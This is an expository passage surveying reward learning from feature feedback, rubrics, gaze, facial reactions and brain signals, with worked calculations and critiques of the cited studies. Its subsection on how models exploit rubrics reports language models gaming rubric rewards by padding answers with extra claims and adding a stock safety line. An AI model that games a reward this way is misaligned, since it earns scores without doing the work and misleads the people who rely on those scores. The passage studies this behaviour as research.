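where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two paths in that feature. With β at 1, the first owner names the laptop with a probability of 0.88 and the second with 0.12, so this answer raises the robot's belief in the first owner from 50% to 88%. The formula works as intended only if more of each feature is better. If a feature has a large negative weight, the formula makes it the least likely one to be named, although people may well name what they most dislike.

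Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. In new traffic scenes, they chose the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time. The study matched the number of comparisons but not the time they took. The comparisons with the extra question may also have been easier. In a pilot, the best-fitting β for comparisons was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. Basu and colleagues suggest this is partly because their algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features.

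In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature instead. It infers from a person's demonstrations which features they neglected, then asks them to compare options that differ in those features and tells them to focus on those features. In simulation, the targeted questions alone improved the learned behaviour by 13% on average after five comparisons. In a study with 12 participants, both the targeted questions and the instruction to focus significantly improved the learned reward, and the instruction also made the work less demanding. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Some participants also disliked having to ignore everything else. Answers given this way contain no evidence about how to balance the neglected feature against the others, and in simulation, when only one feature had been neglected, the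 benefit of the instruction faded as answers accumulated.

### What people leave unsaid

If the owner says "because it stays away from the laptop" without mentioning height, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat the omission as evidence that height didn't matter to the choice. Their software swaps the heights of the two paths and assumes that the owner would still prefer the one further from the laptop. The original answer favours weights with w_laptop + w_low > 0, and the invented one favours w_laptop − w_low > 0. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to both answers gives a best value of exactly zero for w_low. If the person names one of six features, swapping every combination of the other five turns one answer into as many as 32.

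This inference is too strong if people mention only their main reason. An owner who cares about height half as much as about the laptop might well mention only the laptop. The invented comparisons would then push the weight on height toward zero.

The method also asks which option is better on each feature, and combines the two kinds of answer in one training loss:

$$L = (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{comparisons}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{features}}$$

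The second term applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each feature separately, and α was 0.5 in the experiments. In a simulated mushroom-picking task, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on flight booking, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions written by real people.

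In a study with 36 people, 12 gave only plain comparisons, 12 also compared each feature, and 12 did both and described what mattered. Combining all three again produced the most accurate rewards. The group that also compared features took significantly longer than the group that gave only plain comparisons, but the group that did all three didn't. This is odd, since that group had the most to do, so the groups were probably too small to measure the extra effort reliably.

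### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

None of this helps if the feature is missing from the robot's list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that can't explain a push with the features it knows asks the person to teach it a new one. The person gives a "feature trace" by guiding the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. A neural network learns to give earlier states higher values, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the strength of the feature in place of the reward. An average trace has 39 states, which gives 741 pairs to learn from. The network also learns to give the first states of all traces about the same value, and to do the same for the last states. A trace doesn't show whether the feature is good or bad, so the robot uses the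 original push to set the feature's weight. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class traces as purely supplementary feedback.

When an expert gave the traces on a real robot arm, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones than rewards learned from the same number of demonstrations. In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds each taught three features, using ten traces per feature. Rewards built on their features still beat those from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can first teach each feature separately and then show how to combine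 them.

People may also be unable to break down what they care about into features. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show them three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training minimises

$$\max\big(\|\phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_P)\|^2 - \|\phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_N)\|^2 + \alpha, \; 0\big)$$

where ξ_A and ξ_P are the similar pair, ξ_N is the odd one out and α is a margin. Two paths that keep the mug low and away from the laptop should end up close together, even if they pass it on opposite sides. The robot then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using these numbers as features.

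Learning features from similarity judgements takes many answers. With a simulated robot arm, 100 judgements gave features no better than those of an untrained network. In a study, ten people gave 100 judgements each, and the resulting features predicted the two true ones about twice as well as an untrained network's did. The features also worked for people whose judgements were not used in training. But they improved the prediction of preferences much less than in simulation. Some participants struggled to decide which of two paths was more similar to a third when one matched it in height and the other in distance from the laptop. They then had to decide which feature mattered more, a choice the question was supposed to avoid.

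### Do people know their reasons?

People can be wrong about why they prefer something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

Random mistakes of this kind do little harm. When Basu and colleagues made their simulated users worse at naming the decisive feature, learning slowed to about the rate of plain comparisons. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. If the mug's owner cares only about height but always names the laptop, three such answers make the robot 99.8% sure of the wrong preference. Bringing the robot back to even odds would take three comparisons between a low path near the laptop and a high path far from it. Robots should therefore keep asking for comparisons in which the named feature conflicts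 with the others.

Most of these studies can't show how common such mistakes are. In the mushroom task, Peng and colleagues gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate scores with it, so participants could look up the reason for each choice. The driving study is better evidence because people stated reasons for their own preferences and then preferred the result, but it had only ten participants.

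What a person means by a feature may also differ from what the robot measures. Someone who says "too close to the laptop" may be worried about a spill, while the robot measures the horizontal distance from its gripper to the laptop. The robot would then penalize an empty mug as much as a full one. Peng and colleagues assume that software can match words to the right features, which they call challenging in practice. Traces and similarity judgements don't rely on words, but the network can still learn something that merely correlates with the intended feature.

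I find the evidence convincing that teaching features saves data when a few understandable features matter, as in driving or carrying a mug. The evidence is much weaker for tasks where nobody can list the features.

### From attribute scores to rubrics

For a language model, the features can be scores for attributes such as correctness and brevity, each from its own model. The three-part reward for marked errors in text works this way. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, the first answer wins 0.78 to 0.72. With equal weights, it loses 0.60 to 0.75. An engineer can change the weights without collecting new labels, but a fixed list of attributes misses what matters for a particular question.

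A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as a judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding a known pitfall have a weight of 0.9. For the question about South Africa's president, a rubric might require the right name (essential), the right year of election (important) and advice to check a recent source (optional). An answer that gets only the year wrong earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

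Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on the judge's scores without a rubric, it did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence, because HealthBench is scored with rubrics and the researchers used the same judge there as in training. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

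### Who should write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources, using 1,000 HealthBench prompts as the test.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
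| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A good reference answer seems to help about as much as a rubric, and the two together help most. When given a reference answer, the model wrote rubrics that worked about as well as rubrics written by people.

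Other results are less favourable to models. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judging was less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human ones, a gap of 27%. It also found that more computation kept improving results with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given only the question write rubrics that only weakly resemble experts', though showing them rubrics for similar questions helps. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) attributes some of the blind spots in rubrics to writing them from a single point of view, so it has a model write criteria in several roles.

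Engineers can also test whether a rubric gives good work higher scores. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first rubrics for scientific writing gave a language model's text an average of 7.6 and experts' text 3.4. Another model then repeatedly revised the rubrics to favour the experts. On papers it had not used for the revisions, the language model's text averaged 2.7 and the experts' text 5.0. This method works only if the experts' text is better. As a side effect, the revised rubrics rewarded sections that read like miniature papers.

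### How models exploit rubrics

A rubric can't penalise an error that it doesn't mention. If an answer about South Africa's president meets all three criteria but also invents a scandal, it still earns full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a similar rubric that checks only the name of a capital and misses another factual error in the answer. Another rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition has to include, so a wrong one passes.

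*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates failures of the judge, which credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, from failures of the rubric. Stronger judges greatly reduced the first kind but could not fix the second. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures from Mahmoud and colleagues for such a case, in which the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts and the judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. It could also satisfy safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

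Overlapping criteria make this easier. If a rubric separately rewards an answer for being clear, well organised and easy to follow, a neat layout may earn all three rewards. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria and adjusts the weights of those that tend to go together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on one template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. This may stop a model from overusing the criteria in the rubric, but it can't add missing ones. If a program can check part of the task, engineers can add that check to the reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

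## What can be read from gaze and facial expressions?

People show which parts of a scene matter to them by where they look, and their faces often show whether they like what happens there. Unlike rubrics, feature traces and similarity judgements, this evidence takes no extra effort to give, because people look and react anyway.

Suppose a robot's arm moves toward a vase and the robot's owner stares at the vase. The owner may treasure it, may want the robot to throw it out, or may not care about it. Say the owner stares with a probability of 0.8 in either of the first two cases and 0.1 in the third. If the robot initially considers all three equally likely, the stare raises its belief that the vase matters to the owner from 67% to 94%. But treasuring the vase and wanting it gone remain equally likely, at 47% each. If the owner then looks horrified, which has a probability of 0.6 for someone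 who treasures the vase and 0.05 for the others, the robot can be 91% sure that it should leave the vase alone.

People look at hazards as well as at things they like. A driver, for example, watches the cyclist ahead closely to avoid hitting him. Gaze therefore mainly helps a robot find the features that the reward depends on, while a facial reaction is evidence about the reward itself.

### From eye movements to a training signal

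Hundreds of times a second, an eye tracker measures where on a screen a person is looking. Engineers place a small blurred spot at each point and add the spots up to make a heat map, which is brightest where the person looked longest.

*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2018) trained one network to predict this heat map for Atari game images and fed its output into a second network that imitated the player's moves. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe et al., 2019) contains 117 hours of recorded gaze from four amateur players across 20 games. A policy that used a gaze model trained on these recordings scored 115% higher than one without it.

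A policy of this kind needs a heat map every time it acts. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze only during training, through an extra loss:

$$L_{\text{gaze}} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij} \log \frac{g_{ij}}{f_{ij}}$$

Here g is the human heat map and f is a map of how strongly the network responds to each part of the image. Each map adds up to one. Suppose the player looks only at the ball. If half of the network's response is on the ball, the loss is 0.69. If only 1% is, the loss is 4.6. The loss therefore penalizes a network heavily for responding very little to the ball, but only lightly for also responding to the paddle. Saran and colleagues wanted the lighter penalty because people also use remembered information about things they aren't looking at.

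They added the loss to T-REX, the method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The ranking still determines what counts as good, and gaze only influences which parts of the image the reward depends on. With 30 minutes of play per game, scores rose by 390% on average. The standard error of that average was 204 percentage points, so a few games must account for much of the gain. Gaze helped in 15 of the 20 games, which is a more reliable result. It also helped behavioural cloning in 19 of 20, with an average gain of 95% from 15 minutes of play. The heat maps were predictions of where a person would look, made by networks trained on the *Atari-HEAD* recordings.

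Saran and colleagues replaced AGIL's gaze map with a second copy of the plain image, and AGIL still beat ordinary behavioral cloning. Part of its advantage had therefore come from its larger network.

### When gaze helps and when it misleads

Gaze is most useful when a demonstration has two possible explanations. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images from inside the car can predict braking perfectly from this light and never learn about traffic lights. But the driver is looking at the traffic light, which suggests that it is the reason for braking.

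Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving, and trained policies to respond most strongly where the person had looked. They made a heat map of gaze for each image, including gaze from shortly before and after it, because people remember what they have just seen and look at things before they become important. In Atari, the method's gain over plain behavioral cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's gain, and in driving it was 76% larger. The theory behind the method assumes that misleading objects never attract the expert's gaze, though the researchers acknowledge that experts do get distracted.

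The equipment also affects where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that when a device restricts people's movement or view more, they look more at whatever they need to see to monitor the controls. In *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021), people looked to one side of the image before turning that way. These glances help a policy predict the turn, but they don't mean that people cared about anything on that side.

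A lack of gaze doesn't show that something is unimportant either. In one *Atari-HEAD* example, a player guiding a chicken across a road looked at a red car, and a pink car hit the chicken a fifth of a second later.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these robot experiments. It recorded 20 people steering a robot through 40 tasks, producing 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. The operator saw one of three camera views at a time, but the policy uses all three, so software calculated where the gaze point would fall in the other two and assumed the centre of the image when it couldn't. Adding gaze to the training loss raised average success on 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%. Gaze worked best when its influence on training was mild, and recorded gaze worked better than generic rules about where a policy should attend.

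The experiment is good evidence that gaze helps robots imitate people, but less direct evidence about reward learning, because the policy copied actions and learned no reward function. The operators also sat at a screen with an eye tracker, so the experiment doesn't show how well gaze would work when a robot's owner is walking around the kitchen.

A system can also learn where to attend without human gaze. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) does this using the rewards the system earns in training. This method only works if there is already a reward, which is what reward learning is supposed to supply.

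### Reading times without readers

For text, an eye tracker can measure how long someone spends on each word. A reader may linger on a sentence because it seems interesting, confusing or doubtful, so a long reading time doesn't necessarily indicate approval.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, tested whether reading measures, such as the length of the first look at a word and the total time spent on it, could improve a language reward model. They predicted these measures with two existing models, trained on small sets of English eye-tracking data, rather than recording anyone. A small network converted the predictions into the format that the reward model uses for text. The reward model then learned from human preferences in the usual way, using about 6,000 pairs of answers from one of two datasets, OASST1 or HelpSteer2.

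The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score, first without measures of reading and then with the best version of those measures. Guessing would give 50%. The models in the last row were trained on OASST1.

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 (416 pairs) | 65.9% → 70.2% | 65.5% → 71.5% | 66.3% → 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 (364 pairs) | 54.7% → 62.3% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 54.1% → 58.7% |
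| RewardBench | 46.9% → 58.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The gains are consistent, but they probably don't come from human feedback. The predicted measures depend only on the text, which the reward model already has, so they contain no evidence of what any reader thought of the answer. They could still help by showing which words people generally find hard. The extra network might also have helped by itself, as it did in AGIL. Scrambling the reading measures would test this, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their models only with ones without them. Several of those baseline models were barely better than guessing, or worse, which left plenty of room for improvement.

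### Faces that watch a taxi lose money

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied people's spontaneous reactions, whereas most earlier researchers had asked people to teach with their faces. They gave 17 participants $12 each in poker chips and had them watch a simulated taxi that earned or lost money for them. Picking up a passenger earned $6, hitting a roadblock cost $1 and hitting a parked car cost $5. The taxi switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so everyone saw both gains and losses. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

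Software measured the movements of the face and head in each video frame. A neural network then learned to use the measurements from after an event to estimate the probability that the event's reward was 6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about what the taxi was doing, so it could also be used for other tasks.

The taxi learns a reward function by assigning a probability to each of the six ways to match the three values with the three objects. Suppose it hits a parked car and, from the watcher's face, the network estimates a probability of 0.2 for a gain of 6 and 0.4 for each of the losses. The probability that parked cars are worth 6 then falls from 33% to 20%. If four more collisions produce the same estimate, it falls to 1.5%. Weak reactions can therefore add up, although this calculation treats each as independent evidence. But these estimates don't show whether hitting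 a parked car brings a loss of 1 or 5. The real data had a similar problem, because the timing of people's gestures looked much the same around both kinds of loss.

Before training the network, six of the researchers tried the task. They watched the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the objects by value. On average, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one, at 78%, was clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same participants (p = 0.002).

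The researchers then let the taxi learn live from ten new people. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, but it became confident of a ranking with passengers at the top in only three. This test was informal. Because of the pandemic, the participants were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home, and they had less reason to care about the taxi's earnings.

For the test on another task, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. The researchers averaged the network's estimate of how positive the faces looked over each run and over all watchers. The resulting ranking of eight runs agreed fairly well with the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect). This shows that the network can transfer to a new task, but the test didn't cover new people, since the network had trained on the same faces. A household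 robot would also usually have only one or two faces to learn from instead of 14.

The most surprising finding was that smiles, though a large share of all the gestures, didn't clearly go with either gains or losses. Several earlier projects had treated every smile as approval. One of them, by Zadok and colleagues, steered a system toward behaviour that was likely to make people smile. Frowns and nods were more informative in the taxi game. Cui and colleagues also count hand gestures and tone of voice as implicit feedback, but they tested only faces and head movements.

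### What was the frown about?

In the taxi game, frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after an event. Across all gestures, reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event, when people saw it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it. If a robot makes a move every half second, a frown could be a reaction to any of about 13 moves. Gaze has a smaller timing problem. Players need about 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond to what they see, so in a continuous game the recorded action is a response to an earlier image. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by pausing the game at every frame until the player acted, which a robot carrying a mug can't do.

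A frown may also have nothing to do with the robot. Suppose an owner frowns at 30% of the robot's mistakes and 10% of its good moves. A frown then raises the robot's belief that it made a mistake from 50% to 75%. If the owner is reading bad news that independently causes a frown during 20% of moves, a frown raises that belief only to 61%. The taxi watchers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, so the experiment largely avoided this problem. Metz and colleagues argue that a model of feedback should include the person's own state, such as how tired they are, but a robot would have to infer that state too.

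People also differ in how expressive their faces are. The network generally did badly on participants whose faces the researchers had found hard to read. Cui and colleagues suggest training on specific users and warn that a network may misread people from groups underrepresented in its training data. Their participants were all aged 18 to 28 and mostly computer science students, so the results can't show whether the method works for older people or across cultures, which may differ in how they use and read expressions.

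### Consent to being watched

People can choose not to rate an answer, but a camera records everyone in view, including guests who weren't asked for consent. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their views on sensitive topics and use the results to make the messages more persuasive. According to Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, privacy is also one reason why real gaze data for language models is scarce.

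The taxi watchers agreed to be recorded, but the researchers didn't explain how they would use the reactions until the end, which kept the watchers from deliberately teaching the taxi. A company that sells a household robot would have to tell its customers that the robot learns from their faces, and some of them would then exaggerate, hide or fake their reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) instead uses brain responses to errors as a reward, which are harder to fake because they are involuntary.

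## Can brain signals serve as reward?

When someone sees a robot make a mistake, their brain produces a small electrical response, usually within about half a second. Researchers call this an error-related potential and record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Its delay is fairly predictable, so it is easier than a frown to match with the move that caused it, but it is hard to detect reliably.

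### From brain waves to an alarm

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues had twelve people watch a device move step by step toward a target. The researchers averaged the brain responses to wrong moves and subtracted the average response to correct ones. The difference had a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after the move began and a negative peak at about 500, mainly over the front and centre of the head.

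Other experiments found the peaks at different times. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reviews seven kinds of error, including people's own slips, commands that a machine misreads, and mistakes that people only watch. The review found no waveform that reliably identifies any of them. Most learning systems use the brain's response to watching a mistake.

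A robot needs feedback on each move, so software has to detect the brain's response to a mistake from a single event rather than from an average over hundreds. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed over a decade of work and found consistent evidence that it can. The software, called a decoder, is a classifier that takes a short stretch of EEG and predicts whether the person has just seen a mistake.

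Iturrate and colleagues showed each person about 350 moves, 20% of them deliberately wrong, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the EEG from 200 to 800 milliseconds after each move began. Training took 25 minutes on average. The classifier then classified 72.5% to 74.3% of new moves correctly, depending on the experiment. To check that it wasn't merely picking up eye movements, they tested whether a classifier using the same features could identify the direction of a move, and it did no better than chance.

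### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, of which 10% are mistakes. The decoder catches 70% of the mistakes and raises a false alarm on 20% of the correct moves.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct moves | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Only 70 of the 250 alarms (28%) are real. The decoder judges 79% of the moves correctly, whereas a decoder that never raised an alarm would judge 90% correctly.

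False alarms do the most damage when a system acts on each one. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe brain-controlled spelling programs that cancelled a letter whenever the decoder detected an error. The first such program brought no improvement, and in a later one, false alarms affected the whole system's performance.

Learning is more forgiving because it averages over many moves. Iturrate and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for an alarm and +1 otherwise. With the rates above, a correct move earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and a mistake earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If t is the share of mistakes that the decoder catches and f is the share of correct moves that set off a false alarm, then

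$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{mistake}] = (1 - 2f) - (1 - 2t) = 2(t - f)$$

A perfect decoder would give a difference of 2, and this one gives 1. The noise weakens the reward but does not reverse it, however rare mistakes are. A robot can therefore learn from any decoder that is better than chance, but it needs many more repetitions with a poor one.

Suppose the robot makes the same move nine times in the same situation and counts it as a mistake only after at least five alarms. It then catches 90% of mistakes and flags 2% of correct moves, so 84% of the moves it flags are mistakes. This works only if the decoder's errors are independent. If the gripper makes a startling noise whenever it closes, the person may react every time, and repetition will make the robot more confident that a correct move is a mistake.

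Engineers can also use the decoder's probability of a mistake, p, instead of a yes or no. If the reward is 0.5 − p, a doubtful verdict of 0.55 gives −0.05, while a confident 0.95 gives −0.45. But p depends on how common mistakes were in the training data. If half of the training moves were mistakes, p would be 78% for the alarm in the example, when the correct probability in use is 28%. The correct probability also falls as the robot improves, to about 3% once only 1% of its moves are mistakes.

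### Live signals, from a cursor to a robot

In 2015, Iturrate and colleagues used live brain signals to teach a cursor on a line of nine positions, a simulated arm with thirteen positions and a real arm with the same thirteen. Each device started with random moves and had 100 moves to learn where the person wanted it to go. Whenever it reached the target, the software moved it to another position. The devices reached the target an average of 12 to 13 times per run, compared with about 2.3 times for random moves. The arms also learned to reach targets absent from the decoder's training, which suggests that the decoder had learned to recognise mistakes rather than particular movements. However, the arms had only four possible moves and thirteen positions, so they were often in the same situations, which is where averaging works best.

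Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, moved on to three simple grid games. They recorded brain signals from five real people and could do this before training. People watched sample runs, and the software learned a reward function from their responses, so nobody had to watch the system practise. To allow for decoding errors, the software treated the responses as evidence about a policy that usually, but not always, picks the best move. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another. Xu and colleagues report that the method made learning 2.25 times as fast and cut the number of judgements needed by 76%.

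In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a use for even noisier decoders. Seven people watched a simulated robot drive around obstacles while software decoded their EEG live into judgements of its moves. The system used about 1,000 of these judgements to train a helper policy to choose moves that people seemed to accept. The robot then learned from an ordinary task reward, which gave 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. Early in training, the helper policy often chose the robot's moves, so that the robot reached the goal often enough to learn from it. The helper's share of the moves then fell to zero. The brain signals affected only what the robot experienced, and the task reward still defined success, so decoding errors could not permanently distort the robot's goal.

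This worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate and failed for the two at 56% and 57%. In tests with simulated feedback, 60% accuracy was enough and 55% was too low. The task was very limited, with a fixed goal and starting points that varied by at most 20 centimetres in each direction.

### Recorded signals and a simulated arm

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The task reward, r_env, reflected only success and collisions. The researchers added the decoded probability of an error, p, with a weight α:

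$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha \, (0.5 - p)$$

The table gives their results as averages with standard deviations. Path efficiency compares the arm's path with an ideal one, and higher is better.

| Weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
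| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that moderate feedback helps and that too much of it amplifies the noise and makes the arm overcautious. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Standard deviations this large mean that the arm tended to either succeed or fail nearly every time. Whether the averages differ reliably depends on the number of independent training runs, which Kim and colleagues don't give for this table. With five runs per weight, the gain from 0.22 to 0.37 would have a standard error of 0.26 and could easily be chance. With 60 runs, the standard error would be 0.08 and the gain would be borderline, even before accounting for 0.3 being the best of five weights. The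 fall from 0.22 to 0.14 is even less certain. They also claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the collision average rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

The source of the signals is a bigger problem. The arm trained for 250,000 steps. At the two earlier studies' pace of one step every 1.5 seconds, a person would need over 100 hours to watch them all. Kim and colleagues instead replayed EEG from a public dataset by Stefan Ehrlich and Gordon Cheng, recorded from people who never saw the simulated arm. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng in which people pressed a key to indicate a direction, and a real robot turned its head either that way or another.

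The paper doesn't explain how the software matched recordings to the arm's actions. If a rule judged each action and picked a suitable recording, the study tested that rule with realistic noise added. If the recordings played in order, p was unrelated to the arm's actions and could not have taught it which ones were wrong.

Another 2025 study from the same university, by Kim and colleagues, replayed the same dataset and reported a larger effect. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and place it at a goal. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signals, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward and never with the task reward alone. The highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best, whereas 0.5 was the worst in the other study. The two studies used different tasks and slightly different formulas, so neither result is much help in choosing a weight. *Reinforcement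 Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis that describes the same pick-and-place experiment, so it isn't a replication.

### Surprise or disapproval?

A reward should be low when the person disapproves, but the brain also responds to surprise. Part of the error response resembles the P300 (or P3), a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after a rare or unexpected event. The owner of a robot that always crosses the rug may be surprised and delighted when it walks around the rug instead. By the hundredth crossing, the owner may still disapprove but no longer be surprised.

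Decoder training can make this worse. When only 20% of the moves are wrong, every mistake is a rare event, so the decoder may learn to detect rarity instead of error. Some evidence suggests that the signals don't depend on rarity alone. Iturrate and colleagues' decoders stayed about equally accurate as the devices went from random moves, many of them wrong, to mostly correct ones. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also list experiments in which a response still appeared when half the feedback was negative. *Yes or no?* (2024) describes these signals as signs of mental agreement or disagreement with a machine's output, but Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues caution that researchers still don't fully understand what the separate peaks mean. A direct test would make good moves rare and bad ones common.

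Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used the P3 as a penalty. They recorded brain signals from 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. A network learned to predict with 82% accuracy, from images of the road, whether the driver's P3 would be strong. A simulated car then learned to avoid situations where the network predicted a strong P3, so no one had to wear electrodes during the car's training.

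The brain response was much larger when drivers had to brake themselves than when software braked for them, so it partly reflects effort. It also doesn't indicate a mistake by the driver, because the trigger was another car's sudden braking. Penalising the response may usefully train a car to keep its distance, but it could equally discourage a difficult manoeuvre that the passenger wants.

In the braking test, the car trained with brain signals had a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 66 for a car trained on 2,000 pairwise comparisons and 16 for one trained with neither. The comparisons took about ten hours to label. The lead over comparisons could easily be chance, since there were five training runs each and the standard deviations were 31 and 39.

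### Slower signals from blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood oxygen by shining infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but its signal lags brain activity by five to seven seconds. A robot that moves every half second makes another 10 to 14 moves in that time, so the method is better suited to judging a whole stretch of behaviour than a single move.

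Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 2025) recorded brain signals from 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two video games. They trained classifiers to predict from these signals how well the robot or game character was doing. The classifiers' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67 for two levels of performance and 0.46 for three. Guessing would give 0.50 and 0.33.

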